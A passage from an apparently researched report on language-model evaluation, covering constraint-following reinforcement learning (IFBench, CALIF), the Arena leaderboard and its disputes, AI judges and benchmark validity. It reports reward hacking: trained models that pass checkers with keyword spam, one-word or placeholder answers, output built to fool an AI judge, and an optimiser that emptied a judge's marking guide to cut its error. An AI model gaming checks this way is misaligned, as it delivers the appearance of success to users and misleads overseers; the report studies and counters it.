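| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The gain on IFBench is real generalisation, because none of its constraints were in the training data. On its word-level constraints, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. But the trained model lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score, and when GPT-4.1 judged answers against the requests with the constraints removed, it rated the trained model's answers lower than the original model's.

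In one extreme case, the prompt was a maths problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and the answer had to be at least 972 words long, include certain keywords and highlight some passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never attempted the problem.

IFBench scores have since risen well above their 2025 levels. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed the benchmark, reported 82.9% for Grok 4.20 and wrote that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its main index because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. The company still runs the test on new models, and in November 2026 its *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first, with 83.3%.

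Three Claude models scored only 54.3% to 58.6% in Ai2's comparison, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributed such differences partly to what laboratories choose to train for. A model might also score lower because it breaks an awkward constraint to give a better answer, but the benchmark can't be used to check this because it doesn't grade the quality of answers.

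### Measuring the answer as well as the constraint

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues measured constraint satisfaction and response quality separately. For constraint satisfaction, they used the usual IFBench score under the loose rule. For response quality, three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer served the request. The researchers also gave models the same requests without the constraints to see how well they could answer them.

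DeepSeek V4 Pro was the model that passed with only a string of five numbers. The judges gave that answer an average score of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the explanation the model wrote without the constraint.

Among the leading models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. All the models did well on the plain requests, so those with high IFBench scores were not worse at answering in general. Adding constraints lowered quality most in the models that satisfied the most constraints.

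A negative relationship of this kind does not prove that training went wrong, because a model that obeys an awkward constraint has to sacrifice some quality, which a model that ignores every constraint does not. The three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints are better evidence because each pair is the same model before and after RLVR. In all three, constraint satisfaction rose and response quality fell. But Olmo's reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so these pairs cannot show that the constraint rewards alone caused the decline.

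To isolate the cause, Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations using only constraint rewards. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning written before the answer, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell in every configuration, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96. Word-level constraints brought the largest gain in satisfaction and the largest loss of quality, and answers to prompts with these constraints became much shorter.

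Some of the results are clear without a judge. When asked to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times, one trained model answered "config". Before training, the same model had written a good explanation that met the constraint. In another case, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with an unusual symbol in front of each. The trained model put the symbol in front of the four names and defined none of them.

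Another group reached a similar conclusion in the same month. *LIFT* (2026) notes that neither IFEval nor IFBench scores the main task, and reports that this leads to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y an answer. A good model should favour answers that are probable given both the request and the constraints:

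p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it cannot affect which answer is best. Taking logarithms leaves two terms that matter:

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is high if the answer meets the constraints, and the second is high if the answer would be a likely response to the request without the constraints. The checker measures only the first term, so constraint training rewards only that one.

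Suppose a full explanation of vaccines has a probability of 0.02 as an answer to the plain request, the three-word answer has a probability of 0.00001, and both meet the constraints. By Bayes' rule, the explanation is still 2,000 times as probable among answers that meet the constraints, but the checker gives both the same score.

The rule is exact, but using p(y | x) as a stand-in for quality is an assumption. A model's probability for an answer measures how predictable the answer is, and a dull or mistaken answer can be very predictable. Still, in the cases Yoon and colleagues examined, answers after constraint training were both worse and much less likely as responses to the plain request. The Olmo 3 pairs showed the same pattern.

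Adding the missing term to the reward can fail because the new term is also a proxy, which the model can raise without writing better answers. Yoon and colleagues tried adding one for the smallest Qwen model, using the average log-probability of each token in the answer so that long answers would not automatically score lower. The model learned to raise the average by producing long, repetitive text, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Average length more than tripled, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%.

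### How CALIF works

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy, CALIF, that rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a normal range. Before training, the original model writes two answers for each prompt, one given the request and its constraints and one given the request alone. It then calculates how likely each answer is given only the request. The likelihood of the answer written with the constraints sets the lower bound of the range, and the likelihood of the other sets the upper bound.

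| Likelihood of a new answer, given the request alone | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | The checker's reward | Gives credit for the constraints, but no bonus, because the answer may serve the request less well than the original model did |
| Between the bounds | The checker's reward plus 0.1, if at least one constraint is met | Favours answers that meet constraints and still suit the request |
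| Above the upper bound | 0 | Stops the model from gaining by writing very predictable text |

In one published example, the task was to explain relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The model with ordinary constraint training wrote two sentences and used one of them only to state that every sentence ended with an emoji. Its answer had an average log-probability of −5.05 per token, or a typical token probability of about 0.6%. The CALIF model wrote a full explanation with an average of −0.84, or about 43%. If the bounds were −1.5 and −0.7 (made-up values, since the real ones differ for every prompt) and both answers met the constraint, the first would get a reward of 1 and the second 1.1. A repetitive answer at −0.3 would get no reward.

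Even a bonus of 0.1 can affect training, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. If every answer meets all the constraints, the checker scores them equally, and the update favours the answers with the higher bonus.

Sometimes the lower bound is higher than the upper one, because both are estimated from randomly sampled answers. CALIF then gives no bonus. It keeps the checker's reward up to the upper bound and gives zero above it. To see how much the random sampling mattered, the researchers also estimated the bounds from eight answers of each kind, and the results barely changed.

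Both bounds are necessary, as the results for the smallest model without written reasoning show:

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
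| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five configurations, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and kept average quality at about its original level, at 4.59. However, the gain in satisfaction was only 43% of what the checker alone produced.

A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, did not work as well. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore quality to 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, less than one percentage point above where it started. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts much like stopping training early.

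CALIF also beat the original models on 40 of 45 measures across three broader tests of instruction following, in which AI judges apply detailed criteria. Ordinary constraint training beat them on only 14. Six of those 14 came from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with written reasoning. On one of the tests, ordinary constraint training raised that model's share of fully successful answers from 41.1% to 44.6%. The harm may be smaller in more capable models that reason before they answer, although this model's answers on IFBench still got worse.

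### How much quality did users lose?

AI judges gave all the quality scores, and no users rated the answers. Such judges have known biases, including a tendency to score longer answers higher, which could exaggerate the loss in quality when training makes answers shorter. This length bias cannot explain the one-word answer "config", but it makes the size of the average drop, 1.55 points on a scale of 1 to 10, less certain than its direction.

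The judges also rated each answer against the request without its constraints, so they could mark it down for something the user had demanded. Some of IFBench's constraints make this unavoidable. One requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed instead of answering it, and another requires it to ignore all other requests and output one given sentence. A perfect answer to either would deserve a very low quality score. Other constraints, such as using no spaces or putting every word on its own line, make almost any text worse to read. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints may seem unnatural, because they had to choose ones a program could check.

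Unreasonable constraints cannot explain the whole loss, though. Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts where the original model had already met the constraints. The trained model met them too, so compliance did not improve, yet quality fell by an average of 1.26 points. With CALIF, quality stayed the same.

For prompts where only the trained model met the constraints, quality fell by 2.05 points with ordinary training and by 0.28 with CALIF. This second comparison is not entirely fair, because CALIF models met fewer constraints overall, and the ones they learned to meet may have been easier to combine with a good answer.

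Users who state a constraint also usually want it met. The nurse whose cover letter must be under 200 words may be unable to submit a better letter of 300. Suppose an answer that breaks a constraint is worth nothing, and any other answer is worth its quality score minus 1 (the lowest possible score). If passing and failing answers were of equal quality, the average answer would be worth 0.95 before constraint training, 0.88 after it and 1.24 with CALIF. Even for such a strict user, ordinary constraint training would bring no clear benefit. A user who can easily delete a surplus bullet point would lose much more from that training, because they would care more about quality than about the constraint.

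This calculation is rough because the published averages do not show how many answers both met the constraints and were good. It also depends on IFBench's mix of constraints. People who mostly set word limits and ask for lists might see a smaller trade-off than people who set the strange word puzzles on which quality fell most.

Another limit is that the controlled experiments used models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The evidence for the leading models consists of individual answers and a correlation, and no outside researcher can retrain DeepSeek V4 Pro without its constraint rewards to see what changes.

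### Other ways to protect the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed the problem in 2025 and tried adding a reward model trained on human preferences. If an answer met at least one constraint, they added 1 to its reward when the reward model scored it above 7, roughly the model's average score, and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. An answer that met its only constraint therefore got a reward of 2 if it scored above 7 and 0.5 if it didn't. An answer that met no constraints got 0, whatever its score.

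This brought AlpacaEval 2 back up to 31.6, close to the original 33.5. But IFEval ended at 86.1 instead of 92.2, and IFBench at about 30 instead of 44.6, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

Another approach is to use an AI model to judge whether the answer does what the user meant. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`". A model can pass the check by copying `<<title>>` instead of writing a title. The paper's method rewards an answer only if it passes the checks and a language model also finds that it fulfils the request.

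Guo and colleagues measured such tricks with trap prompts that they kept out of the reward, so that the model could not learn to avoid detection. When only programs provided the reward, the rate at which the model used tricks on these prompts rose as high as 66%. They report that the intent check cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A model trained without the check reached 90.0% on IFEval while using many tricks, so the tricks could not be detected from the IFEval score. The trap prompts test for known patterns, such as copied placeholders and meaningless repetition, so they would miss a new kind of trick.

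Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with rewards from an AI judge on two of their models. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the Tülu model scored 5.43 on quality, compared with 5.23 under CALIF, but its constraint satisfaction was lower, at 26.89% compared with 29.78%. The results for the larger reasoning model were similar. The judge reward had an advantage on quality because it used the same scoring instructions as the final evaluation. CALIF needs less computation, with at most one extra calculation for each answer and no separate model.

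An AI judge can also check constraints that a program cannot, such as a request for a friendly tone. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check everything else. With this training, the SFT-only version of Tülu 3 rose from 68.4 to 84.5 on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2. One reason for the AlpacaEval gain may be that Peng and colleagues derived most of their constraints from existing answers, so each was compatible with at least one ordinary response. But 7.9 is a low starting point, and a second model trained the same way slipped from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

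Developers can also repair the damage later. After reinforcement learning, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 scored 25.9 on AlpacaEval, and its answers averaged 253 tokens. Xu and colleagues then trained it on preferences between answers, which raised the score to 59.4 and the average length to 495 tokens. Its IFEval score changed by no more than one point. They also trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter model only on an AI judge's preferences between the model's own answers, without reinforcement learning. It scored 86.1 on IFEval, compared with 85.8 after reinforcement learning with checkers, and a combination of the two methods reached 89.6. A model can therefore learn to follow at least IFEval's familiar constraints without any reward from a checker.

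## Leaderboards built on human votes and AI judges

Developers use human votes and AI judges to score what a program cannot check, such as whether an explanation is good. But a vote only records which of two answers someone preferred, and people sometimes prefer the longer, neater or friendlier answer to the more useful one. The best-known leaderboard based on votes is Arena, which opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and was later called LMArena.

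### From votes to ratings

Anyone can use the site for free. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and can chat further with both before voting for one or choosing "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this design and reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. Arena (2026) says its total has since passed 82 million. According to the company's *FAQ*, votes in modes that show the models' names do not count towards the ranking.

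A plain win rate would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model one rating, R, and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other. In the base-10 form that Arena took over from chess, the probability is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

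*Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, gave GPT-4 Turbo a rating of 1217 and Claude 2.1 a rating of 1118 in December 2023. With a 99-point lead, GPT-4 Turbo's chance of winning was 1/(1 + 10^(−99/400)), or 64%, so voters would prefer Claude 2.1 more than a third of the time. A 10-point lead means a 51.4% chance of winning, an advantage an ordinary user wouldn't notice.

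A computer finds the ratings that make the votes people cast most probable, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) notes that the 400 in the formula and the 1000 that Arena adds to every rating only make the numbers look like chess ratings. At first the site used the Elo method from chess, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve, but most models stay the same after release, so LMSYS switched to a calculation in which the order of votes does not matter.

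The formula can also rank models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, then A is 100 points above B and 200 above C, and should beat C 76% of the time. This only works if one number can describe a model. If A wins mainly on coding questions and C writes better fiction, how often A beats C depends on what people ask.

### Why it looked like an answer to fixed tests

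Chiang and colleagues wanted to avoid the problems of tests with stored answers. Such tests rely on closed questions, can leak into training data, and can't score complex tasks for which nobody can write down a correct answer.

Arena seemed to deal with all of these problems. Visitors bring new questions every day, and they can ask for a bedtime story as well as the date of a historical event. They also vote on answers to their own requests, so they know what they wanted, whereas the hired labellers in the InstructGPT comparison had to guess what a customer had wanted. Chiang and colleagues compared the crowd's votes with those of expert raters and found good agreement.

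Arena's visitors, however, are not representative of all users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that they are disproportionately software developers and that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out most work on long documents. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

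Voters also have to judge the answers just by reading them. Someone who asks what a clause in a tenancy agreement means can say which explanation was clearer, but may not know which was correct, and they vote long before a dispute with the landlord might show them. So Arena measures users' unstated expectations better than most benchmarks do, but its votes contain little information about whether users got the result they wanted.

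### Correcting for style

Some rankings on the site looked odd even to the people running it. The small model GPT-4o mini did very well, while Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang suspected that presentation was part of the reason and extended the Bradley–Terry calculation to test this. For each comparison, they recorded how the answers differed in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The calculation then jointly estimates how much each feature affects votes and how strong each model is.

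In simplified form, with length as the only feature,

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Because the difference in length is divided by the total length, 20 extra tokens matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (a fraction of 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (0.02).

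Suppose two models are equally strong, but one writes 600 tokens and the other 200, so the fraction is 0.5. If γ is also 0.5, a made-up value, the longer answer wins with log-odds of 0.25, or 56% of the time. Ordinary ratings would put the model with longer answers about 43 points ahead. Style control attributes that lead to length and gives the models the same rating.

Length mattered far more than headings, bold text or lists. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

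The correction can take away credit that a longer answer deserves. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer, and often better because it shows the steps, but the calculation cannot separate the value of the steps from the appeal of the length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to run randomised trials to measure how much length itself affects votes.

This kind of correction can also miss things, because it covers only what someone thought to count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and the emotional tone of the answer, since newer models had become noticeably more expressive. The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, LMArena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it went back to uncorrected ratings for its search leaderboard. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*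 (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" in the launch statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. That score put the experimental version in second place, but Meta released a different version.

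Users soon reported that the model performed worse elsewhere than its rank suggested. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers in them as consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena then tested the released version, which was in 32nd place on 12 April.

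In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected developers to, and should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also announced a change to its rules in the statement. Al-Dahle denied a different accusation, that Meta had trained on test sets, and attributed the uneven quality to services that were still setting the model up properly. A developer can tune a model to please voters without training on test questions, so his denial does not explain the gap on Arena.

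Maverick's rank of 32nd was not as bad as it sounds. The Decoder points out that neighbouring models often differed only marginally in score, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used and liked. Maverick also scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Artificial Analysis's index, which combined seven standard tests at the time. The problem was that Meta had advertised the rank of a model that its users did not receive.

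Length and formatting explain only the fall from second to fifth, not the remaining gap between fifth and 32nd. The experimental version may have had a tone that voters enjoyed and style control did not measure, or it may have been better at conversation. Users of the released model lost something only if the second explanation is right, and the ranks alone cannot show whether it is.

### Private testing and unequal data

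Later that month, Singh and colleagues published an audit of about 2 million comparisons between 243 models. Many of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and some had submitted models themselves, as the paper discloses. The team found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten in the first three months of the year, and academic laboratories had tested none. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a developer could test many variants and make only the best one public.

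LMArena rejects the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine models in 2025. It also says that large companies submitted more models because they made more. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy was unclear on this point. Even when the same rule applies to everyone, it gives the biggest advantage to the developer with the most variants to test.

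The audit also found that a few companies received most of the data. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of comparisons, while 83 models with public weights together accounted for 29.7% and another 41 fully open models for 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%. The paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call a model such as Llama "open source". LMArena does not deny that it showed the leading models more often, and says it did so to give visitors a better experience.

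Developers can use this data to prepare for future questions because some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations that reached Cohere's models through Arena and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

To estimate the value of Arena data for training, the team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy received the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from Arena. The team then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors. GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

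| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so one can't draw certain conclusions about Arena scores from the result. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but such a correlation can weaken once developers train models for one of the two.

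The other half of the finding, that the gain did not carry over to other tasks, also has limited support. There is no particular reason to expect practice with chat to help with MMLU's multiple-choice questions, so a flat MMLU score is compatible with a model that has become much more pleasant or useful to talk to. After all, Ouyang and colleagues found that training on varied, open-ended instructions served users better than training on research datasets. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that training on Arena's data greatly improves performance on prompts like Arena's, as judged by GPT-4o.

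In their audit, Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had all but stopped showing 205 models, although only 47 were on its official list of retired models. Removing models can distort the rankings because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model removed before then could not win or lose votes on the later prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two types of task. Withdrawing one model before the second type became common completely changed the final order, compared with a run in which all four stayed. The simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses (one beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the effect on real rankings is probably smaller. LMArena agreed to mark retired models publicly.

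### How lucky is the best of ten?

The sharpest disagreement was about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so this is ordinary statistical noise. (It gives the lower score as 1054, and complains that the paper omitted the intervals, although a version of the paper prints them.)

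Both sides are right about the part they describe. The intervals extend roughly 21 points in each direction, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals. The scores of two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so chance could easily produce a difference of 17. But a company allowed to publish the better of two such scores gains about 6 points on average without improving its model.

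The gain grows with the number of variants. Suppose ten variants are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 10 points. The chance that all ten errors fall below some value is the chance for one error raised to the tenth power. That equals one half when each error has a 93.3% chance of falling below the value (0.933^10 ≈ 0.5), which puts the value 1.5 standard errors above the average. So half the time, the highest of the ten scores is at least 15 points too high. The average excess is 15.4 points.

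| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score (standard error of 10) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

More votes shrink all of these numbers. With 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents whose ratings are known, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. LMArena estimates about 11 points for the same number of variants and votes, which is close enough to be believable.

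The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives far larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about their size. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the fuller description gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that these numbers depend entirely on a variance that the researchers chose arbitrarily. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the best of 10 to gain 100 points, and about 27 points for the best of 20 to gain 50. Neither figure comes from measurements of real variants.

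Still, some variants of a model are better than others, so luck is not the only reason their scores differ. The Cohere team also submitted two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This difference is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real preference among voters rather than luck alone.

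### What fresh votes leave in place

A score that is too high because of luck falls as new people vote, which is the regressional effect again. Adding as many new votes as old ones halves the excess, and adding nine times as many reduces it to a tenth.

The part of a variant's lead that comes from voters' preferences lasts as new votes come in. Suppose the ten variants differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the scores also have a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The best scorer of the ten would score about 34 points above the average variant. About 7 of those points would be luck and would fade with new votes. The other 27 would remain for as long as people kept voting the same way.

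Users gain from those 27 points if voters liked the variant because it interpreted requests more accurately, but they may gain nothing if voters liked it for longer answers with more emoji and praise for their questions. A person who has to read 600 words to find one fact is worse off.

LMArena argues that any boost of real size "has to come from substantial model improvements". The Decoder quotes another statement in which LMArena calls it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences. In both remarks, LMArena assumes that what wins votes is what helps people. The site's own research on style control is the best evidence that this is only partly true. Critics who treat every gain from private testing as cheating make the opposite mistake, because it is sensible for a developer to find out which version people prefer. The dispute about the 11 points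 has attracted more attention than it deserves, because even if LMArena is right about every number, its calculation covers only gains from luck.

### Arena's present rules

LMArena has changed its rules several times since the dispute. In May 2025, it began to label a model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label stayed until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after its release (LMArena, 2025). In September, LMArena replaced this with a broader rule, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Any model that people tested anonymously before its release now has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough fresh votes.

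Developers may still test several variants in private, and only they see the results of those they drop. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither measure and limits the number of variants only by the system's capacity. The rules now do fairly well at preventing high scores that come from luck, but developers can still select variants for whatever voters like.

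The policy does address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants an early score for a model available only on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. These conditions were in force by April 2026, when Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) set them out.

In July 2025, Arena also improved how its calculation reduces the weight of frequent comparisons, which keeps models with many appearances from dominating. It has also begun turning some ordinary chats on its site into comparisons between two models. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. In May 2026, it added a correction for each bias, using the same method as style control.

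In June 2026 Arena opened a leaderboard for agents that relies less on votes. It tracks what people do, such as downloading a file, asking for another attempt or expressing disapproval. Bold text sways these actions less than it sways votes, but they still have to be scored, and the early scoring rules had faults. One score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, which gave models that made many mistakes more chances to do well and gave no credit to models that made none. Arena changed the rule in September so that every turn counts.

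Arena also earns money from companies whose models it ranks, by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. It says these sales reached an annual rate of $100 million within eight months. The income is not evidence of bias in the ratings. Outsiders can check the published code and part of the data, but they cannot check the private tests.

### AI judges and their tastes

AI judges are faster and cheaper than human voters, but like human voters, they give higher ratings to long and well-formatted answers. A developer can also query an AI judge millions of times to look for weaknesses.

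In the first version of AlpacaEval, an AI judge compared each model's answers with those of a reference model, and models could raise their win rates by writing longer answers. Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version in 2024. It fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the quality of the language model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then calculates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length.

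For example, a model that wins 60% of comparisons has log-odds of 0.41. If the calculation attributes 0.30 of this to length, 0.11 remains, and the corrected win rate is about 53%. Arena's style control works on the same principle. Both methods share a weakness because a developer can look for features that the correction leaves out.

Researchers soon built a "model" that ignored every question and always returned the same uninformative text, which they had designed to confuse the judge. It achieved a very high win rate on AlpacaEval, even after the correction for length, so a high win rate does not guarantee that a model's answers contain any useful information. Anyone who read the answers would notice the problem at once, but people who rely on an AI judge usually do so to avoid reading them.

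People are harder to fool with nonsense than AI judges are, but style can mislead them too. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to sound fluent and confident, and paid raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But targeted tests of abilities such as factual knowledge showed that the training had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well.

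Here the fixed tests were right where the raters were wrong, the reverse of the usual complaint about benchmarks. Anyone who chose these models for their ratings would have got worse answers to factual questions. The models were small, and a developer today would train on far more data, but raters can still make the same error because those who don't know the answer have to judge it by how it sounds.

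*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of using AI judges for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrote instructions and kept whichever version scored best. When judging code, the judges gave too much credit for tidy structure, good names and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs.

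In one attempt to improve an AI judge, the optimising model replaced the judge's entire marking guide with a placeholder, leaving its instructions almost empty. The judge was supposed to rate software from 1 to 5, and its ratings had differed from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average. After the change, it wrote text without any ratings, and the surrounding code filled in a 3 each time. Because 3 happened to be closer to the typical reference score than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty guide as an improvement.

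Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its marking guide over six rounds, but agreement with the reference scores stopped rising. Changing the order of the judge's output helped more. Wahi now lets simple mechanical checks overrule the judge, but never lets the judge overrule the checks. The evidence comes from one company's models and from test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so failure rates may differ elsewhere. The reference scores for code also came partly from an AI judge. Engineers set the standard on 15 sets of files, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39.

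## How well scores predict results for real users

A score, including one based on votes or an AI judge's marks, is a useful guide only if it predicts what happens when people use the model. Testing this requires measuring both the score and the result for people. Some studies that did so found close agreement, while others found that high-scoring models gave people little or no help.

### Where benchmarks agree with people

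The most favourable evidence comes from *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), which compares scores on 160 benchmarks with human ratings of Meta's four Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Requests ranged from a recipe for minestrone to a friendlier way of telling someone to stop using the user's parking space. For 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations, paid annotators compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 and rated their preference from 1 to 7. At least three of the 2,104 annotators judged each comparison.

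Most benchmark scores rose with most human ratings. Some of the best predictors were HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology, none of which resembles a chat. A developer could have used cheap multiple-choice tests to predict which of these four models people would prefer.

One exception was ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, which mostly fell as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to push into misbehaving, or that the safety tests were poor. The other exception was ratings for open questions and for help with language, which did not correlate with most benchmarks. The missing correlation for language help is a serious gap because most writing requests to ChatGPT ask for that kind of help.

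All of these correlations were calculated from just four models. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation over four cases is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.8 one time in ten. Coincidence can't easily explain why so many benchmarks agreed, but the 160 results are not independent. The four models differ mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate with each other.

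Schaeffer and colleagues also used the benchmarks to predict ratings. They fitted a formula to three models, predicted the fourth model's ratings, and came close in most cases, though they warn against reading too much into such a small sample. They also found that three underlying factors account for the whole pattern of correlations, but this follows from having only four models. Four scores measured from their own average contain only three independent numbers, so four models can never produce more than three factors.

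### Why a good test can fail among close rivals

A benchmark can sort strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which of two similar models is better. Take the earlier set-up, in which a score is usefulness plus an independent error. The correlation between score and usefulness is then

SD(U) / √(Var(U) + Var(E))

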